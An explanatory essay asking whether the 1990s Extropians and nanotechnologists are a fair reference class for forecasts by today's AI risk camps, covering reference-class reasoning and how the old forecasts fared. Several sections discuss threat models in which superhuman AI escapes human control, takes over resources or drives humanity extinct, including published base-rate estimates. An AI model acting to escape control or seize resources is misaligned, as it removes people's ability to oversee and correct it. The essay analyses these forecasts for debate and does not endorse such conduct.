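# Are the futurist communities of the 1990s a fair reference class for today's AI risk camps?

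## The 1990s futurists, today's AI risk camps and the argument that joins them

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a few small communities of programmers, philosophers and scientists, many of them in California, expected technology to remake human life within a few decades. The best known called themselves Extropians. A related group focused on molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom. Members of both groups sometimes gave dates for what they expected, and many of those dates passed without the predicted event. Some of these people and many of their ideas later entered the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. Sceptics infer that the newer forecasts will fare about as well as the older ones. This base-rate argument applies to hopeful forecasts of AI as much as to fearful ones.

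### The Extropians and the nanotechnologists

The Extropian movement began with a magazine. Max O'Connor, an Oxford graduate from Bristol, moved to Los Angeles in 1987 to write a doctorate in philosophy. He renamed himself Max More because his goal was "always to improve, never to be static". He and another student, Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. They printed 50 copies, according to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, a magazine history of the movement. Morrow coined the title as an opposite to entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997, if the figure in Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) is right. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who knew some of the members and disliked much of their politics.

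The magazine covered transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to become more than human. Contributors wrote about life extension, machine intelligence, space travel and "uploading", the transfer of a mind to a computer. Many Extropians signed up for cryonics, the deep cooling of a body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it.

Politics set More's version of transhumanism apart. The last of his five principles, "spontaneous order", came from the economist Friedrich Hayek and held that free exchange coordinates people better than central direction does. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) reports a poll of the movement's email list in early 2002, in which 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. More than 80% were men and more than half were under 30. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Hartford,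 wrote as a critic who wanted a more democratic transhumanism, but these figures come from the members' own answers.

Members disagreed over whether libertarian politics was part of the definition of extropianism. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom told the list in October 1997 that extropianism included something like anarcho-capitalism, More replied that his principles had never made libertarianism a defining idea. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) withdrew the description and apologised. Three years later, More replaced "spontaneous order" in his principles with the milder "open society".

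More and Morrow also set up the Extropy Institute, in 1990 according to Reason and in 1992 according to Hughes and to Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The institute was small. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British *Observer*, counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people following the email list. The headquarters was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted that the institute was only just scraping by. According to More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, American members paid $30 a year in 1997 for a newsletter and a discount on conferences.

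The conferences drew people whom the membership rolls did not. Hans Moravec, a well-known roboticist, gave the keynote at the first, in Sunnyvale in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave it at the second, in Santa Monica in 1995. On the eve of the Sunnyvale meeting Whitaker (1994), in *(Fwd) PARTY*, invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to his house. (Cypherpunks wanted strong cryptography in private hands, as a protection against governments.)

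For most members, though, the movement was its email list, which started in 1991. Hughes notes that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another. Anyone could join by sending a one-line command to a server. The page *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, puts the traffic at 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over some eight years. In May 1998 the list split in two. More (1998) explained in *META* that one list would stay open to everyone, including "anti-Extropian" people, and the other, for paying members, would spare them further debate about basic values. Bostrom later wrote that the quality of the postings had varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were well ahead of anything in books or journals. He had taken part himself, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but readers can check his assessment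 against the archive.

Several participants later joined the debate over AI or became known for other things. Robin Hanson wrote for the magazine about idea futures, markets in which people would bet on disputed claims, and about what would follow if uploading worked. Hal Finney, a game developer, explained digital cash in seven pages of the tenth issue, and Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, moved to Amsterdam to work for DigiCash, the company developing it. Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998 for transhumanists of any politics.

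Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the younger Extropians, cared chiefly about the Singularity, a predicted period of technological change, usually driven by greater-than-human intelligence, that would be too fast for anyone to foresee what comes after it. He proposed to reach it through "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that could rewrite its own code to make itself ever smarter. In September 1999 he asked the list who had founded institutes like More's and where the first money had come from (Yudkowsky, 1999, *History of ExI and Foresight?*). By the time Goertzel wrote a year later, discussion on Yudkowsky's own email list had led to a Singularity Institute devoted to seed AI.

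None of these people spoke for the rest. In the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, More is quoted as saying that extropy "says extremely little about particular beliefs", and the FAQ notes that some transhumanists did not find the Singularity a useful notion. A forecast attributed to the Extropians is therefore nearly always one person's, from a post, an article or a talk. The 2002 poll comes closer to a collective view. Respondents' average date for the next upheaval that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" was 2017, while 21% expected no such event.

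Eric Drexler belonged to both circles. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the case for the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that would place atoms or molecules one at a time. According to *What is Transhumanism?*, it could build "almost any chemically permitted matter-configuration", including copies of itself. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in the same year to prepare the world for that machine. The institute's *1989* reports that its first conference, held that October, drew 150 invited participants from places such as IBM, Bell Labs and the University of Tokyo. More's crowd was less established, but Drexler spoke at the first Extropian conference, and More ended his 1998 notice about the list by saying he was off to a Foresight meeting. Nanotechnology's advocates hoped it would end most disease and ageing, but they also feared the rapid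 manufacture of vast arsenals, so the older record contains warnings as well as promises.

### The four camps today

Views on advanced AI fall roughly into four groups, though many people are somewhere in between. Much of the disagreement is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change human life at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and probably much faster.

One camp expects catastrophe by default. Its members think that nobody knows how to give goals compatible with human survival to a system much more capable than people, that such a system would be very good at achieving its goals, and that people cannot learn from failures as they usually do if the first serious one is fatal. They want development of the most capable systems to stop. Yudkowsky is the camp's best-known member, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly his Singularity Institute, is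 its best-known organisation.

A larger and more varied camp considers the risk serious but manageable. Its members share much of the worry but put lower odds on the worst outcome, because they expect some mixture of technical research, testing and regulation to work if people do enough of it in time. Many safety researchers at AI companies and universities belong to this camp. Its members disagree about how much development should slow down, if at all.

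Others want faster development. They think the benefits of advanced AI, especially in medicine and general wealth, are so large that every year of delay also harms people. They regard machine takeover scenarios as speculation, and many of them are more afraid of controls on AI, which could leave it in the hands of a few companies or governments. Some in this camp call themselves effective accelerationists.

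The remaining camp expects AI to be a normal technology, a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Electricity was a normal technology in this sense. It changed nearly everything, but this took decades because factories, laws and habits had to change around it. The camp's members expect people to stay in control of AI throughout, and would rather focus on fraud, accidents and unfair decisions than on superhuman machines.

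The first three camps all forecast transformative AI, as defined above, but disagree about whether it will go well. An accelerationist who cites the failures of the 1990s as evidence against predictions of doom is therefore also citing evidence against predictions of cures and wealth. The normal-technology camp makes a different kind of forecast, of slow change, and its position gets stronger if the other camps' forecasts become less credible.

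### Reference classes and base rates

Suppose a couple plans to add a room to their house. They estimate how long each job will take and arrive at a total of five months. This is an inside view, an estimate from the details of the case itself. Their neighbour ignores the plans and asks how the last twenty extensions in the district went. She learns that sixteen finished late and that a typical one took eight months. She is taking an outside view, an estimate from past cases judged similar to the new one. Those twenty extensions are her reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate for that outcome. The base rate for finishing late is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

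The neighbour knows far less about the house, but her estimate may well be better, because a list of jobs leaves out problems nobody thought of, such as a missing permit or an injured builder. Her 80% is still only a starting point, and the couple has good reason to depart from it if the roof is already on after six weeks. She also had to decide which extensions were similar enough to count, and in harder cases that decision can determine the answer.

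With AI, the inside view is based on evidence such as the growth of computing power, what present systems can do and how well their makers can control them. The outside view starts instead from how often earlier forecasts of the same sort came true. If a fair reference class held 40 dated forecasts (an invented number) and four had come true on time, the base rate would be 10%, and a new forecast of that sort would start with a probability of about 10%.

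### The argument in numbered steps

The base-rate argument puts forecasts of transformative AI into a class of this kind.

1. Most dated forecasts of transformative change by the Extropians and the nanotechnology circle failed.
2. Today's AI risk camps form their beliefs in the same way as those communities did.
3. Nothing about AI now sets its forecasts apart from the earlier ones.
4. So forecasts of transformative AI deserve roughly the success rate of the earlier forecasts.

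The base rate comes from premise 1, which covers only dated forecasts because a prediction that assemblers will arrive "eventually" can never fail. But the word "most" would be accurate whether one forecast in three had succeeded or one in fifty, and a one-in-three chance of transformative AI calls for very different conduct from a 2% chance. Getting a number from step 4 therefore requires counting how many forecasts succeeded and how many failed.

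Premise 2 is that the new forecasts belong in the same class as the old ones. It concerns how people get from evidence to a belief about the future and what would make them drop that belief. Some of the same people belong to both communities, which is evidence for the premise, but people can change how they reason, and strangers can make the same mistake.

Premise 3 then rules out any evidence like the finished roof. Someone who accepts the first two premises and rejects this one still starts with a low estimate, based on the old success rate, but has to look at AI itself and decide how far the evidence moves that estimate. A reader who also accepts premise 3 has little reason to look further than the old success rate.

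Much of what the first two camps claim is a conditional forecast: if someone builds AI far more capable than people, it will probably escape their control. Such a claim remains untested until someone builds that AI. A string of missed dates therefore bears directly on when, or whether, such AI will arrive, but much less directly on what it would do.

Hughes made a similar argument in 2002, when he classed belief in the Singularity with millenarian religion and called it a vision of "techno-Rapture", though he granted that, unusually for such beliefs, it rested on rational argument about measurable trends. He was writing before most of the predicted dates had arrived, so he compared it to older movements of apocalypse and redemption rather than counting missed forecasts. A veteran of the Extropians list, commenting beneath *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, disputes that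 the old predictions simply failed. The commenter says that some have "started to come true" and that self-improving AI, once hypothetical, now has public examples that at least technically qualify.

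## What makes a reference class fair

### One case in many classes

In a variant of a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 20 of them have paid. Alfred is in the crowd, so the chance that he sneaked in seems to be 98%. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten former Scouts in the crowd paid, which puts the chance at 10%. He is also one of three Canadians there, two of whom paid, which puts it at 33%. Nobody can look up the figure for Canadian former Scouts, because Alfred is the only one.

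Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates. If all we know about Alfred is that he is a spectator who was a Scout and is Canadian, even a complete record of who paid would not show which class to use. John Venn discussed the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule excludes the 98% rate for all spectators, because the Scouts in the crowd are a narrower class, but it doesn't decide between the Scouts and the Canadians. Taken to its limit, the rule narrows the class until Alfred is its only member.

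Many philosophers thought the reference class problem affected only frequentists, who define a probability as a share of some class of cases. The best-known reply, Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that rival theories have their own versions of the problem, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If Hájek is right, a forecaster who calls her 10% estimate a personal judgment still has to explain why she compared the case with these precedents and not others.

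In some fields the problem is mild. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended the outside view to correct overconfident plans, and Bent Flyvbjerg applied the method to railways, bridges and other large public works. Planners of such works have records of many finished projects, and much the same optimism distorted most of the budgets, so moving a few projects in or out of the class will not usually change the answer much.

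Forecasters have far more freedom in choosing a reference class for a one-off event than for a recurring one. The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* points out that they can almost always pick a class that gives the result they want.

### Forecasters, claims and events

People who propose reference classes for AI risk often group different things. For a class of forecasters, such as the Extropians, the base rate is the share of their predictions that came true. A class of claims might contain every prediction that humanity would soon end, whoever made it. A class of events might contain every arrival of a much more capable species, and the base rate would be how often the older species died out.

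These base rates are estimates of different things, so a low one does not contradict a high one. Suppose that 5% of futurists' dated forecasts came true and that newly arrived, more capable species wiped out 30% of their neighbours (both numbers are invented). Taken at face value, the 5% is the chance that AI more capable than people will arrive by the forecast date, and the 30% is the chance that it will wipe people out if it does arrive. The chance of both is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. A sceptic would therefore be wrong to quote the 5% as the chance that such AI would be dangerous, as would a pessimist who quoted the 30% as the chance of extinction by that date.

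### What classes of events give

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collected dozens of base rates for what might follow the arrival of superhuman AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work.) He wanted a starting point that relied less on intuition, and he quoted Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote that, given equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

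He estimated the chance of human extinction and, separately, the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. He then sorted his measures into classes and averaged them with weights that he chose himself. The arrival of a more capable species got the most weight, and known threats of extinction, such as asteroids, came next. These are his figures for extinction over fifty years:

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
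|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI incidents so far | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Serious product defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

One of these numbers must be wrong, because the geometric mean for AI incidents is above the class's maximum. Freitas-Groff seems to have scaled the means, but not the maximum, from ten years to fifty.

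The calculation for species shows how much a base rate depends on what the class includes. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only member of the class, the base rate is 50%. If the class is all eight species of great ape, dividing by eight gives 6.25%, because as far as Freitas-Groff knew, the other seven had not wiped out any species. Dividing by some 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. The same extinctions therefore give estimates that differ 450-fold, depending on which species count as capable.

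Inventions raise another difficulty because none has yet caused human extinction, so the observed base rate is zero. Few people would conclude that the risk is exactly zero, so Freitas-Groff started with a mild assumption about the rate, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, before looking at any cases. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated rate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), or 1% after 49 of them. He acknowledged that such results depend heavily on the prior. They also depend on a judgment about which inventions would have looked threatening at the time.

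His widest spread of estimates is for takeover rather than extinction, measured as the share of resources that a newly capable species controls after fifty years. He adjusted the fifty years because he expected AI to move faster than humans did. The estimates range from 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹ to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, about 425 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%, and nothing about apes or AI determines which average to use. A few large estimates can dominate an arithmetic mean, while a few tiny ones can pull a geometric mean far down because it in effect averages orders of magnitude.

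Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff put a reasonable starting estimate of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Critics of the method call this reference-class tennis, in which each side keeps proposing a new class. He replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to get a high or low number. Anyone who relies on what humans did to other animals will worry more about AI than someone who relies on asteroids. The exercise is useful for showing this, but a range this wide will not change many minds.

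### Judging an idea by its company

None of those classes contains forecasters, though the character of the forecasters puts many sceptics off. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made this complaint in a talk in Zagreb and put the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). (Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond the human level.) He asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who believe that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of questions, their case seems irrefutable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all the listener's experience suggests that they are a cult. Cegłowski advises trusting that experience over the argument.

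He had reasons to distrust his own sense of being convinced. As a young man in Vermont, he would listen to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists while driving home at night, and arrive sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who once read several alternative histories and believed each one as he read it, until he noticed that they contradicted one another.

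According to Cegłowski, anyone who accepts the danger of superintelligence also has to accept nanotechnology, uploading, immortality and the settlement of the galaxy. He called these beliefs a religion for people who think they have none. Readers of *Extropy* would have recognized his list. He also raised eleven objections to the substance of the argument. But his talk gives only grounds for suspicion, not a base rate, because he did not count how many movements with such beliefs had turned out wrong.

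The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that seeming crankish is some evidence against an idea, but holds that this matters much less to someone who has heard and judged the arguments. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, without considering the engineering, would have lost the money. Had the agronomist Norman Borlaug predicted that he would save a billion lives, the objection that almost nobody does so would have applied to him as much as to any boaster. The response also denies that accepting one belief on Cegłowski's list requires accepting the rest, since a person can worry about AI and think molecular nanotechnology unworkable.

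I̶n̶ ̶t̶h̶i̶s̶ exchange each side is right about a different listener.

MIRI's advice suits people who can check the engineering. Cegłowski was speaking for people who cannot tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, and another argument does not help them. Someone short of time can reasonably set an idea aside because of how it looks, but should count that reason only once. Someone who has already marked AI risk down for resembling a cult should not mark it down again for its talk of immortality or its appeals for money, because those features are part of the resemblance.

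### Predictions of doom and the charge of crying wolf

A more popular argument uses a reference class of claims. People have often predicted the end of humanity and have always been wrong, so the latest prediction is probably wrong too. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay that coaches AI safety advocates in answering critics, concedes that this inference is legitimate but calls it weak and suited to people who have not yet looked at the evidence.

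The reference class is often padded with fears that are not failed predictions of human extinction. In December 2024 the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world. Victorian doctors did suggest that railway travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers wanted the overhead wires buried after a lineman died on them in full view of a crowd. But these were fears of local harm, and the fear of the wires was justified.

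Will Petillo, who wrote one part of *Memetic Judo #1*, proposes a narrower class: warnings that many of the relevant experts supported. He lists overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war, and counts all but the first as real threats that people averted or reduced. Expert support is a sensible criterion, but the list has only four cases, and Petillo admits that he made it from memory. His scoring is also generous, because a warning can hardly fail if it counts as a success when the disaster never comes. Counting the ozone warning as a success is fair, since scientists could measure both the damage and its cause. Nuclear war is harder to defend as a success because experts still dispute whether it threatens the whole species.

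The usual examples of AI safety advocates crying wolf are weaker than they sound. Other sceptics make this accusation because companies keep releasing the models that advocates warned about and no disaster follows. But OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, because of concerns about misinformation and similar misuse, not the end of the world. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, and that period has not ended. The Future Society, a non-profit, did propose strict rules in 2023 for models no larger than some that companies had already released. The proposal looks overcautious now, but it was a precaution against a small chance of disaster, so the absence of a disaster does not make it a false forecast.

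Sceptics have a stronger complaint about warnings without dates. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects catastrophe, so he can neither miss a deadline nor build a record of meeting them. Outsiders have no way to tell whether his forecast is wrong or has just not come true yet.

### The case against any class

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI is too unlike any past event for a reference class to give a meaningful base rate. A car insurer can start with drivers from the same city and refine the class by age or type of car, and choosing a different set of past accidents might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder for a political event such as a Greek exit from the euro, which a forecaster could have grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals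 from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, they think even the best candidates, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Freitas-Groff's range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, is about what they would expect. But they call the difference between AI and ordinary cases "a matter of degree, not kind", so even a poor reference class could supply a little evidence.

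Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record can help. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at forecasting one does not carry over to the other. Records are even less useful for small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Telling from their scores which is better, with 95% confidence, would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A habit of inflating tiny risks would therefore never show up in anyone's record.

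All of this counts against a pessimist's 10%, but it also weakens the base-rate argument. If success with elections is no evidence about aliens, then failure with molecular assemblers is little evidence about extinction from AI. A sceptic cannot use Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to reject other people's numbers and then derive her own 2% from the Extropians' record. Narayanan and Kapoor do not do this themselves, and argue instead that people who want to restrict AI development carry the burden of proof. A reader commenting on their essay objects that uncertainty applies to both sides, and that they themselves confidently claim such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

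They make an exception for milestones, such as test scores and effects on the economy, where success in predicting earlier milestones is evidence of skill. A date for transformative AI is something like a milestone, so by that reasoning the missed dates of the 1990s could still count against new dates.

### Four tests

These disputes suggest four conditions that a fair reference class should meet.

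1. **The forecaster fixes the class before she knows the results.** Otherwise she can choose it for its base rate. With history this is rarely possible, and the nearest substitute is a rule of membership that a stranger could apply without looking up who turned out to be right.
2. **The members share the cause of the error.** Old budgets for railways are a guide to new ones because planners still make the same mistakes. If the earlier cases went wrong for reasons that are absent from the new one, their failure rate is irrelevant.
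3. **The count includes successes.** People remember spectacular failures, and forecasts that came true soon look obvious. Someone also has to decide what counts as true. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with a 96% forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but only because the question defined this by exam results, which they thought meant little for policy.
4. **No closer class is available.** The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, was a member of a Washington club where most of the attendants were black and few members were. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so a far better class was in plain sight.

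Cegłowski's robed visitors are an easy case. Someone who didn't know the outcomes could list past movements that predicted aliens or gods would arrive by a certain date. These movements share a cause of error, since they rely on revelation or on a leader whom nobody may question. An arrival would have been hard to miss, so we can trust the count of successes, which is zero. Unless the visitors can produce another kind of evidence, such as a signal that astronomers can detect for themselves, there is no closer class to move them to, and we can dismiss their prediction.

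The 1990s futurists are a hard case. Sceptics picked them knowing that molecular assemblers had not arrived. A neutral rule, such as "online communities of the 1990s that expected computing to transform society", would also include the cypherpunks, who went to the same parties and wanted a private digital currency, and people now trade cryptocurrencies every day. The futurists may have been wrong because people who long for a certain future are too easily satisfied with the evidence for it. That would carry over to AI, though it fits people who hope for cures and wealth better than those who expect to die. If the dates slipped because of particular obstacles in chemistry, little would carry over to software. The third test requires a proper count that includes the successes.

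The answer to the fourth test depends on what is being forecast. For the date of transformative AI, earlier forecasts about AI itself are a closer class than forecasts about assemblers or life extension, whoever made them. For what such AI would do to people, the record of any group of forecasters is a distant comparison. The species in Freitas-Groff's comparison are closer in one respect, because they had to live alongside something more capable than themselves, though the base rate could be 50% or 0.11%.

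## How the 1990s forecasts turned out

Nobody kept a full list of what the Extropians and the nanotechnologists predicted, so any success rate is based only on the forecasts people saved, which tend to be the striking ones. The surviving forecasts fall into four groups: those whose date passed without the event, those that came true, those whose date has not yet arrived, and conditional forecasts that nobody has been able to test.

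### Molecular assemblers and longer lives

In 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five people who worked on nanotechnology when the first molecular assembler would exist. They answered:

| Panellist | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | 2000 | 5 |
| Robert Birge | 2005 | 10 |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2010 | 15 |
| Eric Drexler | 2015 | 20 |
| Donald Brenner | 2025 | 30 |

All five dates have passed, and nobody has built an assembler, a machine that makes things to order by placing single atoms. Drexler had become known for the idea, yet three of the other four forecasters expected one sooner than he did. The earliest date came from Smalley, an established chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize the following year.

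Smalley later became the assembler's best-known critic. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that Drexler's machine could not work. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for the tiny space where a reaction happens and too sticky to release the atom they were holding. Yet Smalley had forecast an assembler for 2000. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something else by the word. MIT Technology Review, which described him as no trendy futurist, reported his conviction that controlling the structure of materials down to a few atoms would transform computing and medicine. Chemists were already doing some of that in the 1990s. His date was reasonable if he had this in mind, but if he meant Drexler's machine, his forecast was the least accurate on the panel.

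The Extropians' own answer was more cautious than most of the panel's. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, one reader's copy of answers from the Extropy Institute's old website, says nanotechnology could arrive "in as little as ten years" if current trends continue, though the writer's personal guess is more like 20 or 25 years. The answer is undated, and the copy's owner was still editing the page in January 2011. But the answer mentions headlines from 1992 and a web page for a nanotechnology newsgroup, which suggests the mid-1990s. Even if it was written at the end of 1999, the 25 years ran out at the end of 2024.

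His estimate assumed no world wars or "enormous economic upheavals". A generous scorer could therefore excuse the missed forecast because of the 2008 financial crisis, though few readers would accept that.

The same answer contains a better guess about what would go wrong, from the cypherpunk Tim May. He had pointed out that the main barrier was money, because each step towards an assembler needed a profitable use to pay for the next. Computer chips had such uses at every stage, but molecular machinery largely did not. Pescovitz's 1997 newspaper article, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, reported that practical applications were still scarce. It opened with three images that would strike even optimists as a little preposterous: cell-repair machines in the blood, tiny terabyte memory chips, and dirt turning into Caesar salad. Shops now sell fingernail-sized terabyte memory cards, which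 the ordinary chip industry developed without assemblers. The other two images remain as far-fetched as they were.

Life extension has a similar record. In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither has happened, though any estimate for a date still in the future could prove right.

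Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the most widely read writer on the Singularity, made a forecast that was easier to check. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Anyone who benefited fully from those gains would have no fixed lifespan. American life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year at the time, and the world's by about 0.3, much of it because poorer countries were catching up. By 2016, 15 years after the forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

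Some members of the Extropians list knew that such forecasts tend to turn out wrong. In a 1996 message about naive extrapolation, *PREDICTION*, Sullivan recommended an old article full of confident forecasts to anyone who liked to attach dates to theirs. One of the article's illustrations showed a couple dining in a lunar colony, above a swimming pool and a golf area. The caption gave no year, which Sullivan called a "good move."

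### Digital cash and betting markets

The communities' most successful forecasts are hard to score because hardly any of them included a date. Hal Finney, Szabo and another list member, Wei Dai, were discussing digital money more than a decade before Bitcoin appeared in 2009. People trying to identify Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor usually suspect one of the three. Members of the list also discussed smart contracts, agreements that a program carries out automatically, long before they were in wide use.

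Robin Hanson's idea futures are another example. In 1995 The Observer presented them as the sort of thinking that makes a reader feel "the ground shifting beneath you". People now use prediction markets, which work on the same principle, to bet on elections, wars and much else. Hanson also hoped that such markets would speed up the growth of knowledge, and it is less clear that they have.

These people also wanted digital cash and betting markets to exist, and several worked on building them. That makes their correct predictions less impressive as foresight, though it is hard to build something useful if you are badly mistaken about what is possible.

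The base-rate argument counts only dated forecasts, so it leaves out most of these successes but still includes the assembler. A fair scorer who added the undated successes would also have to count the undated misses, and there is no obvious point at which a forecast that something will happen "eventually" becomes a miss. She can conclude at most that a tally of missed dates makes the Extropians look worse than a history of their ideas would.

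A few forecasts with specific dates came true. Kurzweil had expected a computer to beat the world chess champion in 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997.

### Dates that lie ahead

Most of the best-known forecasts about AI itself are not yet due. The Extropian FAQ gives "about the year 2035" as the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity and supports it with a hardware calculation.

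By the FAQ's figures, a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and each synapse can fire up to 1,000 times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits per second. A personal computer of 1998 managed about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. For the cost of hiring one engineer, a company could buy about a hundred of these machines, which together would process some 2 × 10¹² bits per second, about 50,000 times less than the brain. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, closing that gap takes sixteen doublings (2¹⁶ is 65,536), or 32 years from 1998, which is 2030. The FAQ does not account for the other five years.

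The 2035 date probably comes from the 1990s, though it could be a later revision. The calculation uses figures from 1998, but the same answer describes how clock speeds levelled off at about 5 GHz and how the industry then began using several processors at once. Nobody could have reported that in 1998, so somebody rewrote at least part of the answer later.

The calculation also leaves out software. In his 1993 article *The Age of Robots*, Hans Moravec wrote that by the early 1970s, programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot-control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and did much worse than a six-month-old child. No one could have predicted from a total for computing power whether reasoning or robot control would come first.

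Other forecasters gave similar dates. Moravec had predicted in 1988 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by 2030. Kurzweil predicted machines with human-level intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Yudkowsky told the list in 1998 that, unless a war destroyed civilisation, nothing recognisably human would be left in the solar system by 2050 "at the absolute latest".

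Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, gave two versions of his forecast in a 1993 essay. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range is still open. Sceptics and admirers can therefore judge his forecast differently by quoting different versions.

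It is too early to count any forecast with an open date as a failure, or to count recent progress in AI as a success. Four of these forecasts, from Moravec, Kurzweil, Vinge and the FAQ, have dates between 2029 and 2035. All four concern AI or its hardware, while the clearest failures concern chemistry and medicine. A base rate calculated in 2026 therefore leaves out most of what these people forecast about AI, and the same calculation in 2036 could look much better or much worse.

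### Forecasts that waited for another invention

According to the FAQ's account of uploading, if nanotechnology "as popularly conceived" becomes available, it will provide far better computers and tools for examining a living brain without destroying it. Researchers should then be able to model a person's brain neuron by neuron, and the model should have the same personality as the original. Nobody has this nanotechnology, so the rest of the account remains untested. Its absence makes uploading less likely to arrive soon, or at least by that route, but does not refute the claim that a good enough model would have the original's personality.

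Cryonics is in the same position. According to the FAQ, microscopes show that freezing mostly leaves large cracks whose edges fit together like a jigsaw, so a technology that works molecule by molecule has a good chance of repairing them, though this is "far from a certainty". Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who worked on nanotechnology, proposed testing cryonics by freezing a group of patients, waiting 150 years, and seeing how many of them doctors can revive. The control group is everyone who chose burial or cremation. He meant it partly as a sales pitch, because a patient who signs up and is never revived has lost only the fee. On his schedule, the results are not due until well into the next century.

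Hanson's 1994 essay on what would happen if uploads came before other kinds of AI is a purer example of a conditional forecast, since it does not depend on uploads arriving by any particular date. Armstrong and Sotala cite it as a conditional forecast in *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 study of AI forecasts. Economists can examine the reasoning in such an essay, but the passage of time alone cannot show whether it was right.

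The nanotechnologists' fear of rapidly built arsenals also belongs in this group. Such an arms race would require assemblers, which don't exist, so the warning hasn't been tested. The 1990s forecasts that have been tested therefore provide very little evidence of how well these communities judged danger.

### How other forecasters did

Missing a date by decades would count against the Extropians in particular only if other people had done better. Kurzweil, who was more their ally than their spokesman, is the best documented comparison. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he began studying technological change because he saw companies fail more often from bad timing than from being unable to build what they intended. He has published enough dated predictions for others to grade his timing.

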